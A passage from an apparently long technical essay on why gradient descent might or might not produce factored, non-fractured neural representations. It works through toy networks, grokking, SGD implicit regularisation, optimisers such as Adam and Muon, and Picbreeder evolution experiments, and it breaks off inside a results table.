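Disentanglement researchers face a related problem when they try to recover, from unlabelled data, the independent factors that produced the data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proved that this is impossible in general without assumptions about the model or the data.

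Suppose there are d ≥ 2 independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), with joint density p₁(z₁) × … × p_d(z_d). According to the theorem, infinitely many one-to-one maps f entangle the factors completely, so that every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z, yet f(z) has the same distribution as z.

The proof extends the rotation from the two-neuron example. With two factors, it goes as follows:

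1. Replace each factor by its rank within its own distribution. The ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution was.
2. Convert the ranks into values g₁ and g₂ that follow the standard bell curve. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(g₁² + g₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin.
3. Rotate. Distances stay the same, and so does the density. The rotation used earlier takes the point (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which is also at distance 1.
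4. Undo the first two conversions. The new factors have the original distributions, but each of them now depends on both of the old ones.

If a process G turns the factors z into data, then undoing f and then applying G turns the entangled factors f(z) into the same data, with the same frequencies. More data therefore won't help distinguish z from f(z).

The theorem implies that something besides the data has to select the factored solution, such as the choice of activation functions, a regulariser or the taste of Picbreeder's visitors. This applies equally to gradient descent, evolution and any other method that has only the data to go on, so the theorem favours neither side and doesn't imply that gradient descent must produce entangled representations. Even modest assumptions can be enough. For example, if the factors are independent, don't follow a bell curve and are mixed only by weighted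 sums, standard methods can recover them up to order and scale.

The theorem also applies only loosely to the skull experiment. It assumes data in which the factors vary, but a single picture of a skull contains no variation in the width of its mouth. The picture therefore provides even less information about the right controls than the data the theorem assumes. And the theorem concerns only the mixing of factors, so it doesn't show whether a network stores the same regularity several times.

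### Intervening inside the network

Someone with access to the network can examine its internals as well as its outputs. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues that examining the internals is necessary, because different internal mechanisms can produce the same results under every intervention on observable quantities. The skull networks are an extreme case, because their outputs match at every pixel.

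Thomas describes a system by energies, functions that are lowest when a mechanism's requirements are met. The system settles where the total energy is smallest, and an intervention edits one term and lets the system settle again. For example, a face with eyes of size e and a mouth of width m might have the energy (e − 2)² + (m − 3)², so it settles with eyes of size 2 and a mouth of width 3. A face with the energy (e − 2)² + (m − e − 1)² settles at the same values, so the two look identical until somebody intervenes. If an intervention holds the eyes at 4, the mouth stays at 3 in the first face but moves to 5 in the second, because the second face's mouth depends on its eyes.

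This gives a clear criterion, which is that editing one mechanism should change only the things that ought to depend on it. Weight sweeps are only a rough version of this test because one weight may not correspond to one mechanism. Thomas provides a mathematical framework and leaves experiments to future work, so the paper argues for its further claim that ordinary training systematically produces FER but does not test it.

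The criterion also requires someone to decide what should depend on what. In a representation of a face, separate controls for the eyes and the mouth seem natural, but a good representation might link the jaw and the cheeks, because dropping the jaw stretches the cheeks. In a large model, nobody has a complete list of the right parts. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't yet distinguish a fractured entangled representation from a high-quality one that is alien to people, and they call for better measures. No existing measure covers both halves of the definition of UFR unless someone first specifies what to look for.

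| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of neurons | Visible disorder and missing symmetry | Features spread over several neurons | Little for CPPNs, but impractical when there are too many possible inputs |
| PCA | Rotated factors that differ in variance | Factors that are correlated or equally variable | One calculation per layer |
| Single-weight sweeps | Controls that lie on one weight | Controls spread over several weights | Many redrawn pictures and a person to judge them |
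| Random-direction sweeps | Regularities that survive blind changes | Separate controls in particular directions | The same as single-weight sweeps |
| Compositional score | Whether the object survives a change to one weight | Mixed controls and redundancy | One picture and one query to the judge per non-zero weight |
| Selectivity | Neurons that follow a single factor | Rotated codes and duplicates | Knowledge of the true factors |
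| Total variation | Rapid fluctuation | Asymmetry, duplication and mixed controls | Very little once the activation maps exist |
| Edits to internal mechanisms | Unwanted side effects of a change | Faults outside the chosen list of parts | A prior account of what should depend on what |

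## Why would gradient descent reach an entangled solution?

The data alone can't single out a factored solution, so something in the training has to. In a network with only a few weights, you can work out by hand which solutions gradient descent favours.

### Learning |x| in two ways

Suppose the task is to learn y = |x| from four examples, at x = −2, −1, 1 and 2. Two networks that can do this are

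Network A: a·relu(ux) + b·relu(−vx)

Network B: w·|ux|

where relu is the ReLU activation function. With every weight at 1, both networks fit all four examples perfectly. Network A draws the right half of the V with u and a and the left half with v and b, so it stores the slope twice. Network B stores the slope once and uses it on both sides.

As long as the weights are positive, the mean squared errors are

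L_A = (5/4)[(au − 1)² + (bv − 1)²]

L_B = (5/2)(wu − 1)²

In network A, the gradient for u is (5/2)a(au − 1) and the gradient for a is (5/2)u(au − 1). Neither contains b or v. Both come only from the examples at x = 1 and x = 2, because relu(ux) is zero when x is negative. Nothing in the training links the two halves, and their slopes end up equal only because the data have the same slope on both sides.

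If u rises from 1 to 1.2, network A gives 2.4 at x = 2 but still gives 2 at x = −2. Network B gives 2.4 at both, which is wrong but symmetrical. The networks also differ when they are trained only on positive inputs, here x = 1 and x = 2. If every weight starts at 0.5, both networks initially compute 0.25|x|. Training raises the product au to 1 in network A but leaves b and v unchanged, so the output at x = −2 stays at 0.5. Network B gives the correct answer there, 2, because symmetry is built into it. That symmetry would make it wrong for negative x if the target were flat there.

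Network A is fractured but not entangled, because its two halves don't interfere. Entanglement comes from the random weights at the start of training, which make each neuron in the first layer of the skull network depend to some extent on x, on y and on the distance from the centre. This mixing doesn't increase the error if later layers can undo it, as in the rotated code for the eyes and the mouth.

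### A tie that the error leaves open

Networks A and B illustrate a general argument that the loss is underspecified. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, and more than one internal arrangement gives the right outputs. Both premises hold for the skull, where the evolved weights and the trained ones produce the same picture, so the loss doesn't favor the factored weights. Gradient descent could still find them if some other feature of the training favors them.

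A regulariser can do so. Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the error. With all weights at 1, that sum is 4 for network A and 2 for network B, and no other perfect fit is cheaper in either network. To let a single network choose, combine the two:

Network C: a·relu(ux) + b·relu(−vx) + w·|sx|

With positive weights, this network fits perfectly whenever au + ws = 1 and bv + ws = 1. The shared part, c = ws, can therefore take any value from 0 to 1, with the separate parts, au and bv, each supplying the remaining 1 − c. The squares of two weights whose product is c add up to at least 2c, so the smallest sum of squared weights that fits perfectly with a shared part of c is 2c + 4(1 − c) = 4 − 2c. This is lowest at c = 1, where the network shares everything.

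But weight decay doesn't remove every kind of duplication. If two |x| neurons each supplied half the slope, each would add 1 to the penalty, for the same total as a single neuron that supplied all of it.

An evolutionary algorithm that scored candidates only by their error would also fail to distinguish a factored solution from an entangled one with the same error. Kumar and colleagues expect FER to appear under evolutionary algorithms too, and under optimisers that use curvature as well as slope, especially when the search has a single fixed objective. They leave open the possibility that gradient descent behaves differently when it is used to search for novelty.

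### How much of weight space is factored?

If many weight settings fit equally well, training may usually end in an entangled one because there are more entangled settings than factored ones. Do and colleagues quantify this idea for a network with L hidden layers of W neurons each and a target built from P reusable parts. Their volume ratio ρ is the volume of weight space occupied by compositional solutions divided by the volume occupied by all low-error solutions.

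In their proof, a compositional solution assigns each part to its own neuron in the first hidden layer. There are W!/(W − P)! ways to do this, or roughly W^P in a wide network. Solutions in general can place the parts, and spare copies of them, in any of the layers, which gives at least W^(PL) arrangements by their count. Dividing one by the other, ρ shrinks at least as fast as

W^(−P(L−1))

For three parts and two hidden layers, this is 1/W³, so doubling the width makes compositional solutions eight times rarer. According to the theory, three parts fit best in two layers of six neurons, and even there ρ is at most 0.0026. For ten parts, the corresponding bound is 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. According to Do and colleagues, this rarity is a precise reason why scaling alone tends to produce fractured solutions.

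The count can be disputed because the proof multiplies by the number of places where copies could go but does not account for the freedom lost in fixing their weights. A spare copy works only if its weights are close to particular values, which reduces the volume of solutions that contain it. If a compositional solution leaves those neurons idle instead, they can have almost any weights, which increases its volume.

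A second premise is that the probability of training ending in a region is proportional to the region's volume. Do and colleagues themselves point out that this need not hold, since a small region can attract many training runs if the surrounding slopes lead into it. They suggest that compositional solutions have this advantage because they are flatter, so the error rises more slowly when the weights change. They argue that changing one part of a compositional network leaves the other parts unchanged, whereas a change in a fractured network disrupts neurons that have to work together. In their simulation with stripe patterns, compositional solutions were flatter in every architecture.

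The |x| networks don't show this advantage. Raising u to 1.2 gives network A an error of 0.05 and network B an error of 0.1, because B's shared weight affects both halves. But network B has fewer weights, and the curvature summed over all the weights is 10 for both networks. Sharing therefore concentrates the sensitivity in fewer weights without necessarily reducing the total.

Do and colleagues also state that ρ approaches 1 at the best architecture, so any successful run must end in a compositional solution. That contradicts their upper bound of 0.0026. Their simulation gives some support to the idea about width. In a preliminary version with ten runs per architecture, the share of runs that ended in compositional solutions peaked at a width of six and fell in wider networks. But they classified the runs by selectivity, which a rotation alone can lower.

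### Greedy steps and skills learned together

Gradient descent is greedy, in that no step takes account of what would be useful later. This works against a shared mechanism that lowers the error only once it is nearly complete.

The skull network may be such a case. Suppose a Gaussian neuron in the first layer receives px + qy + rd + k, where d is the distance from the centre and k is a constant. Its output is symmetrical between left and right only if p is zero or q, r and k are all zero. Random starting weights satisfy neither condition, but lopsided neurons can each correct some patch of the picture straight away. As they reduce the error, less of it remains to drive the search for a symmetrical arrangement.

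Gradient descent stops changing the network once the fit is perfect. If network C has reached au = bv = 1 with w and s at zero, every gradient is zero and the two halves stay separate. Sampling the data randomly doesn't change this, because the error on each example is also zero.

However, the argument assumes that partial sharing has no immediate advantage. If a half-formed shared mechanism already lowers the error more than a separate one does, greedy steps will build the shared mechanism.

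The order of learning may also matter when one skill depends on another. A child usually learns arithmetic before physics. A network trained on everything at once gets gradients for physics problems before it can add reliably, so it may learn one makeshift method of arithmetic for physics and another for calculus. Kumar and colleagues argue that if the network later learned a better method of arithmetic for calculus, its physics would not benefit. In Picbreeder, by contrast, a symmetrical pattern could appear early, and neurons added downstream of it could inherit the symmetry.

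The premise here is that the dependent skill starts to form before the basic one is usable, and this isn't always so. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be −1 or 1, and consider the target

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

This is a staircase function, in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new variable. All three terms are in the data from the start, but the target is correlated with x₁, so a network can find x₁ first, then use it to find x₁x₂, and then x₁x₂x₃. The last term alone would be much harder to learn, because it has no correlation with any single variable or the product of any pair. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo et al., 2025) cites a proof that specialised deep networks can learn staircase functions efficiently when SGD trains them layer by layer.

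The evidence from picture-drawing networks is less encouraging. Do and colleagues found that their method produced orderly features in networks trained to draw one picture, but not in an MLP trained to draw three. They think the MLP built similar parts several times because the pictures needed different depths. But the three pictures showed different objects with little in common, so we can't infer what would happen if a network learned to draw many skulls.

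### A compact solution may exist and still be hard to learn

The arguments so far depend on a compact solution existing. Danhofer and colleagues ask when one exists and whether a network can learn it from examples, and the two questions have very different answers.

They call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it can be built from smaller functions that each take only a few inputs, and the number of these smaller functions is at most polynomial in d. They prove that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently has this property, since any efficient program corresponds to a circuit of simple logic gates with only a few inputs each. A deep network with matching structure can approximate such a function to accuracy ε with on the order of d/ε² weights, while a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of 1/ε^d. For ten variables and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants,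 that is 1,000 weights for the deep network and ten billion for the one with a single hidden layer.

A function that a small circuit can compute may still be hard to learn. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich and colleagues, which assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs, however the algorithm represents what it learns. This limit applies to evolution as much as to gradient descent. It is a worst case, though, and Danhofer and colleagues list several classes of function that are learnable, including staircase functions. More generally, a compositionally sparse function becomes learnable if the training data include examples of each of the smaller functions that make it up, as when a text spells out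 the intermediate steps of a calculation.

This explains why training may not find the evolved skull weights even though they exist. It doesn't explain why the trained network's representation is entangled, because the theorem concerns failure to learn the function at all, and the network did learn to draw the skull. Compositional sparsity is also a weaker property than UFR, because a function can be broken into simple pieces without reusing any of them. For example, a circuit of small gates can contain ten copies of the same subcircuit.

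### Why gradient descent might favour the shared solution

On an opposing view, gradient descent has a built-in tendency towards general and simple solutions. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, proposed that it is biased towards general circuits, where a circuit is a group of neurons and connections that together do one job. Network C shows one way this could happen.

Suppose all six weights of network C start at 0.01 and we train it on the four examples in very small steps. The weights u and a get gradients only from positive x, and v and b only from negative x. But w and s, the shared part, get gradients from both, so they grow twice as fast relative to their size. By the time the network fits the data, the shared part supplies about 99% of the slope. This happens without any penalty on duplication, because the shared part gets gradients from more examples.

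By the same reasoning, a counting mechanism that works for ten kinds of object receives gradient updates from examples of all ten, while one that works only for bricks receives them only from examples of bricks. This is a reason to expect varied data to favour unified representations, and it fits the common observation that neural networks tend to learn the strongest regularities in their data first.

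This result depends on the starting weights, the training data and the network's structure. If all six weights start at 0.5 instead of 0.01, the shared part supplies only 61% of the slope, because the separate parts start large enough to supply much of it before the shared part outgrows them. If the weights start at 0.01 but the network trains only on positive x, the shared part loses its advantage and supplies half the slope, so the output at x = −2 is about 1 instead of 2. Most importantly, network C has a symmetrical neuron from the start. In the skull network, training would have to make one before the extra gradient could have any effect.

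Depth is another possible source of simplicity. *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks* (Huh, 2024) argues that deep networks favour low-rank solutions. The rank of a layer's activity is the number of independent patterns needed to describe it. Huh trained ReLU networks of various depths on linear functions with ranks from 1 to 64. Shallow networks reached zero training error, but the fit worsened as depth and rank increased, even though deeper networks can in principle represent more.

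A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose each of ten layers passes on one pattern at full strength and halves the strength of another. The second pattern ends up at 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of its original strength, so the stack transmits little besides the first. Huh emphasises this architectural effect, but accepts that the data and the optimiser also influence how simple the solution is.

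In the |x| example, the better-factored network has lower rank. Over the four inputs, the hidden neurons of network A have the values (0, 0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0, 0), which are two independent patterns, while network B has only one, (2, 1, 1, 2). But rank is generally a poor guide to factoring. Rotating the code for the eyes and the mouth mixes the two in every neuron but leaves the rank at 2, and adding exact copies of a neuron doesn't raise the rank either. A bias towards low rank can therefore remove some kinds of fracture, such as separate halves, but not mixed controls or exact duplicates.

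### Grokking and the modular-addition circuit

The best evidence that gradient descent can reach a clean algorithm comes from modular addition, which is how hours add on a clock (9 + 5 = 2). In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers on a clock with 113 positions. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using all of the training pairs at every step, with strong weight decay. The network fitted the training pairs within about 1,400 steps but did badly on the unseen pairs for thousands more steps before it learned to answer those too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

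Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, so that a becomes the point (cos θa, sin θa), where θ = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. It combines the two numbers using the identities

cos θ(a + b) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

sin θ(a + b) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb

and then gives each possible answer c the score

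cos θ(a + b − c)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. Sums of 113 or more need no special treatment, since adding 113 to a number moves it round the circle a whole number of times. With k = 1 alone, the answer next to the correct one would score 0.998, which is too close to 1. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up the scores, because a wrong answer that nearly matches on one circle is usually far from matching on the others.

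This circuit formed gradually. Nanda and colleagues tracked it by removing the five frequencies from the network's output during training and measuring how much worse the network did on the training pairs. From about step 1,400 to step 9,400, the removal did more and more damage, so the network was coming to rely on the circuit even while its answers to unseen pairs remained poor. Performance on unseen pairs jumped only in the clean-up that followed, up to about step 14,000, when weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circuit on those pairs.

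Network C with weight decay goes through a similar change. Suppose it has settled on separate halves, with w and s tiny but not zero. Weight decay shrinks u, a, v and b slightly, until the small error this causes pushes them up as hard as the decay pulls them down. The same error pushes w and s up from both halves, so relative to their size they get twice the push that the other weights get, but no more decay. They therefore grow, imperceptibly at first, until they replace the separate halves. The training error stays low throughout, and the change comes later when the weight decay is weaker.

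How general this is depends on when grokking occurs. Power and colleagues, who named the effect in 2022, found that the delay grew steeply as the share of pairs used for training fell. Grokking needed regularisation in Nanda and colleagues' experiments, but Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that it can happen without any. They attribute the usual failure without regularisation to rounding. After a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the standard classification error by scaling up all its scores, which changes none of its answers. Eventually the computer rounds the probability of the correct answer to exactly 1, the gradient becomes zero and learning stops. When they changed the calculation to avoid this rounding, networks grokked without weight decay. Sheppard and colleagues (2026) shorten the delay with a learned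 regulariser.

Modular addition therefore rules out the strong claim that gradient descent can't find a compact general algorithm. But the conditions were favourable, because an exact rule covers every case and memorising thousands of pairs requires larger weights than applying the rule, so weight decay favours the rule. A network that draws one skull has no unseen cases, and nobody knows how much larger its weights are than those of an orderly solution that gradient descent could reach.

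People often describe grokking as a contest in which the general circuit outcompetes the memorised answers. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) began with a similar Darwinian picture, in which gradient descent selects circuits, but came to think that this takes the hardest part for granted, which is defining a circuit and its environment. The picture's predictions depend on those definitions, and the obvious ones don't seem consistent. Network C's formula has three separate terms, so the boundaries between its circuits are given, but in a transformer somebody has to find them. The essay suggests working backwards, by looking for parts that training selects together. Until someone can do that reliably, the claim that gradient descent prefers general circuits is hard to test outside cases that people have already analysed by hand.

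### Does a simple function have factored internals?

The evolved and trained skull networks appear to compute the same function, so a tendency towards simple functions can't explain why training would produce one set of weights rather than the other. Only a tendency towards some ways of computing that function over others could explain it. Weight decay and a bias towards low rank are at best partial forms of such a tendency.

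The modular-addition network shows the gap even in a favourable case. It is unified in that one procedure handles all 12,769 pairs, whereas a memorising network would store each answer separately. But it carries out that procedure five times, at five frequencies, with separate weights for each. One could see the repetition as a way to make the answer more certain, or as a mild form of fracture. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) found that some networks trained on the same task instead average the two points on the circle and compute the answer from the direction of the midpoint. The method a network learned depended on details of its architecture, although the function was the same.

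People also find it hard to understand networks that compute simple functions. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks trained on algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest that Hilton and others at the Alignment Research Center believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into one with 432 and did not fully understand it. This is limited evidence of disorder, because a factored network can use a method that people don't recognise, and a network of separate, duplicated parts can be easy to understand. Whether a network counts as understood also depends on the standard used. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable even in very large models, but that is a lower standard than accounting for everything a network computes.

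## Does the randomness of stochastic gradient descent matter?

Gradient descent and NEAT both start from random weights. SGD also picks a random minibatch of the data at every step, and an evolutionary algorithm makes random mutations. "Stochastic" in SGD refers only to the choice of minibatch.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps mutating its networks however well they perform. The noise in SGD, by contrast, fades as the network comes to fit every training example, because every minibatch then gives a gradient close to zero.

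The trained networks in the skull experiment learned from full batches, so minibatch noise can't have caused their entanglement, though adding noise might have helped. Kumar and colleagues use "conventional SGD" to mean training a fixed architecture towards a single target, however the data are sampled.

### A regulariser that nobody added

Minibatches can change which solutions training favours. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, considered one pass through data split into m minibatches. They proved that if the steps are small but finite, the average result over all orders of the minibatches stays close to the path of perfectly smooth descent on a modified loss:

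L(w) + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ(w)‖²

The first term is the ordinary error on all the data. In the second, ∇Lₖ is the gradient of the error on minibatch k, and ‖∇Lₖ‖² is its squared length, which is large when a step on that minibatch would change the weights a lot. The sum divided by m is the average of these squared lengths over the minibatches. The factor η/4 gives the second term more influence when the learning rate η is higher.

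Suppose a network with one weight is trained on two minibatches, whose gradients are 3 and −3 at one setting of the weight and 1 and −1 at another. The full gradient is zero at both settings, so full-batch descent could stop at either. The extra term is 9η/4 at the first setting and η/4 at the second. If the ordinary error is the same at both, SGD therefore favours the second, where the minibatch gradients differ less.

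Smith and colleagues tested the theory on an image classifier. Explicitly adding the extra term to the loss improved test accuracy when the learning rate was low. In another test, they replaced each step with 16 smaller steps on the same minibatch, which leaves the sampling noise roughly unchanged but weakens the extra term. The best accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%.

The effect depends on each step using only part of the data, not on randomness. According to the same analysis, stochastic gradient descent also follows the modified loss when it goes through the minibatches in any fixed order and then in reverse.

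For the skull, however, the extra term is the same for orderly and tangled solutions. Any network that draws the picture perfectly has a zero gradient on every minibatch, so the term is zero. It could still influence the weights earlier in training, before the fit is perfect. The strength of this effect is hard to predict, because the derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of minibatches is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation.

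### Noisy data and the choice between solutions

If the training targets contain random errors, the minibatch gradients never vanish, and SGD can keep moving between solutions that are equally good. Arditi, Xie and colleagues studied this in *Learning the identity* (2026), using a network trained only to output its input, with random noise added to every target.

In the simplest version, the network multiplies its input by p and then by q. Every pair with pq = 1, such as 2 and ½ or 1 and 1, is correct. SGD quickly reaches one of these pairs and then drifts slowly along the others until p and q are both 1 (or both −1), where the average squared gradient is smallest. That average is proportional to p² + q², which is 2 for the pair 1 and 1 but 4.25 for 2 and ½.

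With 16 inputs, the outcome depends on the noise. If the noise is equally strong in every coordinate, SGD settles on a first layer that rotates or reflects the input and a second layer that reverses this. According to the theory, every rotation is equally good, so this kind of noise wouldn't turn the rotated code for the skull's eyes and mouth back into a tidy one. If one coordinate has 16 times the noise variance of another, the first layer stretches the noisier coordinate twice as much and the second layer shrinks it back. Weight decay reduces the stretching but doesn't remove it.

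This is the closest published work to a test of whether minibatch noise affects factoring. It shows that SGD can select among internal arrangements of the same function, though it doesn't always select the simplest. The arrangement also depends on how the weights are parameterized. Each layer in these experiments adds a learned correction to its input. When Arditi and colleagues wrote each correction as a product of two matrices, the corrections shrank to zero without weight decay, leaving the simplest solution. But the main experiments use small linear networks and don't test whether a network computes the same thing twice.

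Network C, a·relu(ux) + b·relu(−vx) + w·|sx|, whose shared part is c = ws, does allow such a test on paper. If the targets contain fresh random noise at every step, the average squared gradient at a correct solution is proportional to

(a² + u² + b² + v²)/2 + w² + s²

The separate weights count for half because each is unused on half of the examples. When the two weights in each product are equal, the total is 2(1 − c) + 2c = 2 for any c. The noise therefore evens out the weights within each product but favors neither sharing nor duplicating. Weight decay favors sharing because it penalizes the separate weights in full.

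### Would stochastic collapse unify a fractured network?

Noise can also simplify a network more drastically. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) identified arrangements of weights that SGD can't leave once it enters them. Two neurons of the same kind with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients from every minibatch, so they remain identical. A neuron whose weights are all zero remains inactive if its activation function outputs zero for an input of zero.

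Noise can pull the weights towards these traps. Close to a trap, the noise is proportional to the distance from it, so each step multiplies that distance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average distance across runs stays the same, but one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.75, so after many steps almost every run ends up very close to the trap. Strong enough noise can overcome a gradient that points away from the trap, and the network then loses a neuron that would have lowered its training error.

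Chen and colleagues found large clusters of nearly identical neurons in two image classifiers trained with SGD. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons. Changing the batch size tests sampling noise more directly, but its effects were complex.

Collapse could help with one kind of duplication that weight decay tolerates. Two |x| neurons that each supply half the slope could become identical and act as one, though both would remain. But collapse can't unify the two halves of network A, because its neurons respond to opposite sides of zero, and making them identical would leave one side of the V undrawn. Similarly, making the neurons for the skull's left and right eyes identical would leave one eye undrawn.

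Sampling can even make the weights in two matching halves of a network differ. If the halves of network A start with equal weights, full-batch descent on the four examples changes both equally, but a minibatch that contains only x = 1 changes only the right half. Chen and colleagues leave to future work how symmetries in the data interact with these traps.

If noise silenced the two separate neurons in network C, the shared one would be left, but if it silenced the shared neuron, the network would be fractured. The condition that Chen and colleagues derive for a single neuron compares the noise with the signal available to that neuron and does not include reuse. In the skull network, any collapse would also have to happen before the fit became nearly perfect, because the noise disappears after that.

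### Matching SGD without the noise

Other methods can replace whatever minibatches contribute to accuracy. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on all 50,000 training images at every step. It did badly with the settings that suit SGD, but they then closed the accuracy gap with SGD in stages.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on unseen images |
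|---|---|---|
| SGD with minibatches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch with the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, trained longer with an adjusted learning rate | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a cap on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The gradient penalty is the extra term from Smith and colleagues' modified loss, computed here over fixed groups of 32 images. Adding random noise to the full gradient didn't close the gap, and the better of the two kinds of noise tested reached only 79.25%.

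These runs still flipped and cropped the training images at random. Geiping and colleagues removed that source of randomness too, by preparing ten altered versions of each image in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD. Minibatch noise is therefore unnecessary for good accuracy on this task, but it could still affect how well factored the network's representations are.

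More recently, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) compared full-batch and minibatch training on recognising coloured handwritten digits, where colour offers a shortcut. Both methods fitted the training data perfectly, and accuracy on new images was 97.10% for the full batch and 98.06% for minibatches. The paper also examined how the network's output for each image responds to changes in the weights. After full-batch training, these responses separated the images clearly by colour and mixed up the digits somewhat, whereas after training with minibatches of 128 they separated the digits well and mixed up the colours.

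Sampling can therefore change which features a network relies on, but this doesn't make the network factored. A factored network would represent digit and colour separately.

Noise that researchers add on purpose may improve internal organisation more than the randomness of stochastic gradient descent does. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that such noise made the connections of small networks more modular, though stronger noise also raised the test error. A network with modular connections can still have fractured representations.

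### Adam, Muon and second-order methods

Other optimisers change the step that gradient descent takes, whether or not they use minibatches. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradient. This makes Adam's steps depend on the neurons' axes, unlike those of plain gradient descent.

The rotated code for the eyes and the mouth shows how Adam differs from plain gradient descent. Suppose each neuron in that layer has an adjustable constant, and only enlarging the eyes reduces the error. In the tidy layer, Adam's first step raises the eye neuron by η and does not change the mouth neuron. In the rotated layer, the gradients for the two neurons are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, but Adam's first step raises both by η. The eyes then grow by 0.6η + 0.8η = 1.4η, and the mouth changes by −0.8η + 0.6η = −0.2η, although changing the mouth does not reduce the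 error. Plain gradient descent keeps the ratio, so it changes only the eyes in both layers.

The little evidence there is suggests that Adam does not favour codes that line up with the neurons, even though those codes avoid such side effects. Do and colleagues repeated their stripe-pattern simulation with three optimisers, all on full batches. Muon gave the largest share of compositional runs, followed by plain gradient descent and then Adam. Their measure gives a higher score when each neuron follows one factor, so Adam should have had an advantage if it lined features up with neurons.

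Muon treats a layer's gradient as a matrix and rescales it so that all the independent patterns of change in it have about the same strength. Plain gradient descent learns strong patterns first. According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), full-batch Muon learns all the patterns in parallel, but with small minibatches it too learns the strong ones first. A weak pattern's gradient often changes sign from one minibatch to the next, so its steps largely cancel, while a strong pattern's steps add up.

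If later skills need to build on earlier ones, as Kumar and colleagues argue, the order of learning may matter for factoring, so the same noise may matter more under Muon than under plain gradient descent. The paper also found that larger batches gave activity of higher effective rank in vision and language models, but rank is weak evidence of whether controls are separate. The stripe simulation had no noise, so this effect of noise can't simply explain Muon's lead there or its higher scores on picture networks pruned with Do and colleagues' own method.

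Comparing optimisers at a single batch size can be misleading for the same reason. Adam usually trains language models better than SGD. But *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that SGD is competitive on models the size of GPT-2 with small batches and careful tuning of the other settings, and it links Adam's usual advantage to gradient noise.

Second-order methods use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. The classic one, Newton's method, takes the step

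w ← w − ηH⁻¹∇L(w)

where the matrix H records how each slope changes as each weight changes. Dividing by the curvature lets the method take long steps where the loss bends gently and short ones where it bends sharply. But it also stops when the gradient is zero. In network C, moving from separate halves to a shared part along the line of perfect fits changes neither the error nor its slope, so the curvature in that direction is zero as well and gives no reason to share. Nor does Newton's method favour the neurons' axes, because its steps are equivalent under any rotation or stretching of the weights. There appears to be no experiment that tests whether second-order methods produce FER, as Kumar and colleagues expect.

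### A test of minibatch noise alone

There also appears to be no published experiment that varies only minibatch noise and measures how factored the resulting networks are. The layerized skull network would be a good place to start, because its architecture is known to be able to represent a factored solution. The experiment would train the network twice from each set of random starting weights, using all 65,536 pixels at each step in one run and a few hundred randomly drawn pixels at each step in the other. Both runs would use the same learning rate and number of steps, and the experiment would compare the networks at equal training error. A third run, with fixed minibatches in a fixed order, would separate the effect of splitting the data from the effect of randomness.

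The noise fades as the network learns a clean picture, so the experiment should also include pictures with fresh random errors in their colours, and networks that learn many skulls. Judges who didn't know which run produced each network could then look for early symmetry and for directions that change one feature at a time. The experiment would need several learning rates, because the implicit regulariser grows with the learning rate and a single low setting might hide its effect.

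## What in evolutionary search yields factored networks?

Picbreeder differed from gradient descent in much more than its randomness. The site had no fixed target, and in the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared before faces. Its networks started small and changed by random mutation. Users bred only from offspring they liked, and people tend to like symmetry. Any of these differences could explain the orderly skull network, and a few experiments have changed some of them while keeping the rest.

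### The same algorithm with a fixed target

If evolution by itself produced orderly networks, NEAT should produce them with or without a target. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used NEAT to evolve six Picbreeder pictures again, this time with each picture as an explicit target.

The experiment used Picbreeder's mutation code and activation functions but replaced the user with a formula that scored each candidate by how closely its grey values, and the differences between neighbouring pixels, matched the target's. The population was 150 instead of 15, and each run could last 30,000 generations. A run succeeded if its average error fell below about 5.75%.

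| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Generations: original | Generations: second time | Nodes and connections: original | Nodes and connections: second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 6 and 5 | 19.5 and 23.4 |
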